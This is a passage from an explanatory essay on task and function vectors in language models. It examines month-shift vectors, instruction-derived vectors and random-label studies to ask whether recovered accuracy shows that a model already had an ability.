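- **The vectors improve the answers.** Even with the least faithful set of vectors, average accuracy on bare queries rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

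Yet many of the vectors made the model name a month adjacent to the one in the query, whatever the value of k. To measure this, the experimenters subtracted the fraction of answers that were adjacent months from the fraction that were correct. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where an adjacent month is correct or nearly so. The resulting margin is 1 if the model always performs the intended shift and −1 if it always gives an adjacent month.

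| Months in the demonstrations | Average distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The rise in average accuracy hides this failure, because an average over all 12 shifts can triple even if most of the vectors never produce the intended answer. On a bare query, the model repeats the input month, which is right only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, close to the 0.26 that the experimenters measured.

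The experimenters blame the low diversity of the demonstrations. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, but the prompts from the four-month sets repeated the same few months. They suggest that three distinct examples don't fully determine the task, and that naming a neighbouring month is the closest familiar alternative. Low diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the model performs the correct shift when demonstrations of the same kind are in the prompt. The information about k must reach the answer in a way that the averaged head outputs don't capture.

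The 12 vectors were also very similar, with a common component that made up 80–95% of each one. That component may represent something general, such as "give a nearby month", with only a small correction for the size of the shift. If low diversity weakens the correction, the general part would dominate. The experimenters tried 672 settings for the layer and strength of the insertion, and none gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

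The sets differed in more than diversity. The four that failed were all ranges of consecutive months, while the two that worked were not restricted in this way. Testing demonstrations from four months scattered across the year would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one small model and one family of tasks. Hendel and colleagues' method gave negative margins even with all 12 months, so its results couldn't show whether diversity matters for task vectors too.

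The margin could still be useful for other tasks, because it needs no extra runs of the model, only a plausible rival task and a count of the answers on which the two tasks differ. For capitals, the rival could be "name a large city in this country". A researcher would then test countries whose capital is not their largest city and count how often the model names the largest city instead, such as "Sydney" for Australia rather than "Canberra".

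## What recovered accuracy shows about abilities the model already has

The month vectors raised accuracy without conveying the intended task. But suppose that a vector does convey it, as the antonym vector seems to. It's then natural to conclude that the model could do the task all along. The argument for this has five steps:

1. The model fails on bare queries.
2. The vector is the same for every query, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one.
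3. With the vector inserted, the model correctly answers queries that played no part in making the vector.
4. The model's weights must therefore compute the answers.
5. So the zero-shot score understated the model's ability.

The model almost certainly already has the ability to do tasks like naming capitals. However, some steps in the argument from recovered accuracy are weaker than they look, and there are easier ways to show this ability than inserting a vector.

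### A bare query doesn't state the task

The first step is true as a measurement, but a bare query contains no instruction. Davidson and colleagues measured how much the missing instruction matters on about 50 tasks, nearly all from Todd and colleagues' collection. The table gives average accuracy for six of their 12 models. For the instructed query, they averaged over the five best instructions for each task.

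| Model | Bare query | Instructed query | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction alone closes 92% of the accuracy gap between bare queries and prompts with ten demonstrations. In the instruction-tuned version, it closes the whole gap.

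Accuracy on bare queries also falls as the models get larger, while accuracy with instructions or demonstrations rises. Instruction tuning has the same effects. The smallest base model has the highest bare-query accuracy of the six models, so bare queries do not measure ability. Perhaps the better models are more likely to respond to "Egypt" with something sensible other than "Cairo", such as a full sentence.

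These instructions were better than most users would write. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, read some demonstrations of each task, then wrote up to 200 short instructions and a similar number of longer ones. Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each model on separate training data.

The recovered share depends heavily on using the bare query as the baseline. If the baseline query included an instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have no gap for a vector to recover, because its accuracy is 0.851 with an instruction and 0.846 with demonstrations. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B would still have a gap of 0.11.

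### Vectors made from instructions

An instruction such as "Map country names to their capitals" contains no worked examples, so a vector made from instructions can't contain answers copied from demonstrations. This makes it a useful check on the second step.

Davidson and colleagues adapted the function-vector method to produce such vectors. They average each head's output over 100 instructed queries that the model answers correctly. To choose the heads, they also need prompts that don't convey the task. Todd and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations, but an instruction has no pairs to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues instead replace it with one of three kinds of text:

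- a string of random tokens that the model considers about as probable as the instruction
- a fragment of ordinary text, such as "The adult cattle egret"
- an instruction for a different task, such as "Provide the plural version"

They average each head's causal effect over the three kinds of replacement, then build and insert the vector as Todd and colleagues did, using the top 20 heads.

In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. In practice, writing the instruction in the prompt works much better, with accuracies of 83% and 85% in the two larger instruction-tuned Llama models in the table.

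The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations share seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads. Instructions and demonstrations therefore rely on partly overlapping mechanisms.

Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The two vectors may also carry complementary information.

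These results support the fourth step of the argument, that the weights compute the answers. If the model gives the same capitals when prompted with an instruction as it does with a set of demonstrations, the capitals are unlikely to come from anything specific to the demonstrations.

### When there are only a few possible answers

A vector that is the same for every query can still raise accuracy a lot if the task has only a few possible answers. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as "positive" or "negative", and the vector adds 4 points to the model's score for both labels. The model outputs the word with the highest score.

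| Prompt | Score for "The" | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, no vector | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad review, no vector | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Good review, with vector | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bad review, with vector | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Without the vector, the model always starts a sentence with "The", so its accuracy is 0%. With the vector, it gets both reviews right. The model could already tell good reviews from bad ones but answered in the wrong form, so the argument's conclusion is correct here.

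Suppose the model can barely tell the reviews apart. There are 100 reviews, half of them good, and the model gives the correct label a higher score than the wrong one for only 60 of them. The same vector raises its accuracy from 0% to 60%. If accuracy with demonstrations is 70%, the recovered share is 60/70, or 0.86. But always answering "positive" would score 50%. Above that baseline, the vector recovers only 10 of 20 points, and the model has shown little ability to judge reviews. If 80 of the reviews were good, always answering "positive" would score 80%.

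In this example, the second step is true but misleading. The vector doesn't contain the answer for any particular review, but it promotes two answers, and each review's correct answer is one of the two.

A simple remedy is to let the model choose only among the permitted labels, even without a vector. Min and colleagues do this in their zero-shot tests. In the example, the bare-query score would then be 60%, and the vector would add nothing.

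The problem hardly affects tasks with many possible answers. Todd and colleagues' dataset has 197 countries, so a model that always named the same capital would be right about 0.5% of the time. A vector might still make capitals in general more likely, as the vocabulary test suggests, but the model would have to pick the right one.

Promoting the labels doesn't always raise accuracy. GPT-J's sentiment vector decodes most strongly to "positive" and "negative", but it has little effect on the model's accuracy at judging reviews. A constant vector that promotes the labels could explain a real result, but this has to be checked for each task.

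### An invented code

The third step requires queries that played no part in making the vector. To see why, imagine a code in which "table" means "river", "green" means "seven", and so on for 20 words, with no rule behind it. On the bare query "table →", the model can't know the answer. If all 20 pairs are in the prompt, a good model can find "table" and copy the word that follows it. Its accuracy might rise from 0% to 100%, which shows that it can learn the code from the prompt even though it didn't know the code beforehand.

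A vector extracted from this prompt might work on bare queries if it stored the 20 pairs. It would then contain every answer while being the same for every query, so the second step would be false. The vector would have enough room for the pairs, but the model might have trouble reading out the right one. The poor results on sorting strings by length suggest that it might not be able to do this from an extracted vector.

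Testing the model on other words would rule out this explanation, because neither the prompt nor the weights determine what those words mean in the code. So it matters that test queries appear in neither the demonstrations nor the dummy query. Davidson and colleagues, for example, make their vectors from 70% of each dataset and keep the other 30% for testing.

A model can succeed on new queries without already having had the whole task. Suppose a code's rule is to translate a word into French and give the last letter. The demonstrations might be "dog → n, red → e, house → n", from "chien", "rouge" and "maison". A model that works out the rule can answer "t" for "cat", from "chat". Its knowledge of French and spelling comes from its weights, but it gets the combination from the prompt. If a vector from this prompt worked on new words, it would show that the model already had the necessary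 parts, but it would be misleading to say that the model already knew the code.

### Random labels and new labels

Real tasks fall somewhere between naming capitals, which the model must already know, and the arbitrary code, which it must learn from the prompt. Researchers have changed the labels in the demonstrations to find out where these tasks fall.

Min and colleagues tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones reduced performance by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, although it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

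This suggests that the models already had the ability to do most of these tasks. They can't have learned the right mapping from random labels, and the demonstrations did more than restrict the answers to the permitted labels, since the zero-shot test already restricted them in this way.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, performance usually fell by 5 to 16 points if the model predicted labels in the ordinary way. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tested. The demonstrations therefore seem to help partly by giving the model examples of the kinds of inputs and answers the task involves.

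One weakness of this evidence is that some of the models, including GPT-J, did little better than guessing on many classification datasets when they predicted labels in the ordinary way. Random labels could not have lowered their accuracy much on those datasets.

Pan and colleagues tried to separate task recognition from task learning. They tested models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification datasets, using three kinds of labels:

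- **Correct labels**, which allow both recognition and learning.
- **Random labels**, which allow only recognition.
- **Arbitrary symbols**, such as 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one. Each prompt uses one code consistently, but the code changes between prompts, so the model has to learn it from the demonstrations.

With random labels, accuracy changed little as the models got larger or received more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved steeply. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with symbols as with correct labels. LLaMA 65B also improved but did not match its accuracy with correct labels.

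Few-shot success is weaker evidence of prior ability in large models than in small ones, because large models are better at learning from the prompt. But the symbols test requires little learning. There are only two ways to match two symbols to two classes, so a model that can already sort the reviews only needs to find out which one applies. When the underlying task was harder, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with symbols improved less with model size.

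Random labels can also make recognition look like learning. For example, "b → c, f → g" shows the next letter, and "b → a, f → e" shows the previous one. The inputs and outputs are letters in both cases, so the model can identify the task only from how they are paired. A model that knows both tasks would still do badly if the pairs were shuffled. Pan and colleagues' definition counts using the pairing as learning, even though the model may just be choosing between two tasks it already knows.

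This could help explain why shuffling correct demonstrations lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.20 in Davidson and colleagues' tests. Their tasks include naming capitals and translating words, where the model usually gets the answer from its weights, so losing newly learned mappings can't account for most of this drop. Shuffled pairs also mislead the model by suggesting that the answer is unrelated to the query.

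Wang and colleagues found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. By adaptively combining two small models, they outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights. A model's few-shot accuracy at any point in training thus depends on both abilities, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

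*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests recognition more directly, by giving a model one correct demonstration and checking whether its label brings up a word for the task. For example, "Berlin" after "Germany" should bring up "capital", and "Red" after "Apple" should bring up "color". The models passed on some datasets but failed on others, such as film reviews, where "sentiment" did not stand out. But a missing word doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the task, since GPT-J's French-to-English task vector worked without decoding to any such word.

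Han and colleagues investigate the link between task encoding and few-shot accuracy. Even a strong link wouldn't show whether a model had recognized a task it already knew or learned a new one from the examples, because a model that had just worked out a new rule would also need to represent it somewhere.

### Few-shot prompting had already shown the ability

Recovered accuracy suggests that the zero-shot score understated the model's ability, but this is usually clear before anyone makes a vector, because the model has already done the task with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues average the attention heads' outputs only over prompts that the model answers correctly. Davidson and colleagues need 20 successful prompts for each of five instructions, and leave out tasks where a model doesn't reach that number. These methods can't reveal an ability that prompting missed entirely, because they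 produce a vector only when prompting works.

The vector does help to rule out one alternative explanation, that the model answers only by comparing the query with each demonstration.

Recovering few-shot accuracy on capitals adds little to the case that the model already had the ability, because the few-shot answers must have come from the weights anyway. Recovered accuracy is more informative for tasks where the model might rely on patterns in the demonstrations, such as classifying strings by length. But for those tasks, the vector might carry a rule the model has just inferred from the demonstrations, which makes the argument for prior ability less secure.

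Composed vectors are the main exception, because some of them beat few-shot prompting. Besides the capitals result, GPT-J scored 0.95 with a composed vector on capitalising the last word in a list, compared with 0.75 with ten demonstrations and 0.76 with a vector extracted from the combined task. The reported variation between runs is at most 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. Ten demonstrations didn't bring out everything that GPT-J could do.

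This is the best evidence that a vector can reveal an ability that few-shot prompting understates. The vectors for the simpler tasks, though, came from prompts that GPT-J answered correctly, so prompting had already shown that it could do the separate steps. The composed vector showed that the model could combine them. Todd and colleagues' comparison also doesn't include a query that states the combined task in words, so it's unclear whether that would have worked as well. And the vector's advantage isn't consistent across tasks or models.

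### Failed vectors and fitted vectors

A vector's failure is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. The vector may miss part of the task, be inserted at the wrong layer, or specify one operation when different queries need different ones, as in the letter-case mixtures.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averages 77% on Davidson and colleagues' tasks when the prompt contains an instruction, so it can do most of them. Yet its own instruction vectors worked badly at the usual layer, layer 11 of 32. They worked best at layer 15, while vectors from demonstrations worked best at layer 8. A researcher who tried only the usual layer could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

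Davidson and colleagues then took instruction vectors from the instruction-tuned version and inserted them into the base model. Accuracy rose substantially, nearly matching what the same vectors achieved in the instruction-tuned model. The base model could evidently do the tasks when given a suitable vector. The same was true of Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but in the Llama 3.2 models the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

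To argue convincingly that a model lacks an ability, a researcher would need to show that it fails with clear instructions, with demonstrations, and with vectors at several layers. Even then, another method might elicit the ability.

When a fitted vector succeeds, the ability may have come from the fitting. An optimiser with access to the correct answers might even find a vector that makes the model give the right answers for the arbitrary 20-word code without examples, although the model had never learned the code.

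Testing on new queries helps, but it isn't enough when the task has few possible answers, such as giving a word's first letter in upper case. A useful control would be to fit a vector of the same size to an invented version of the task, in which words starting with "a" get the answer "Q", words starting with "b" get "F", and so on. The model can't have learned this mapping beforehand. If the fitted vector still worked on new words, high accuracy on the real task would be weak evidence that the model could already do it. Comparing how many labelled examples each version needed would then be more informative. If the real task needed far fewer, the model probably already had much of the ability.
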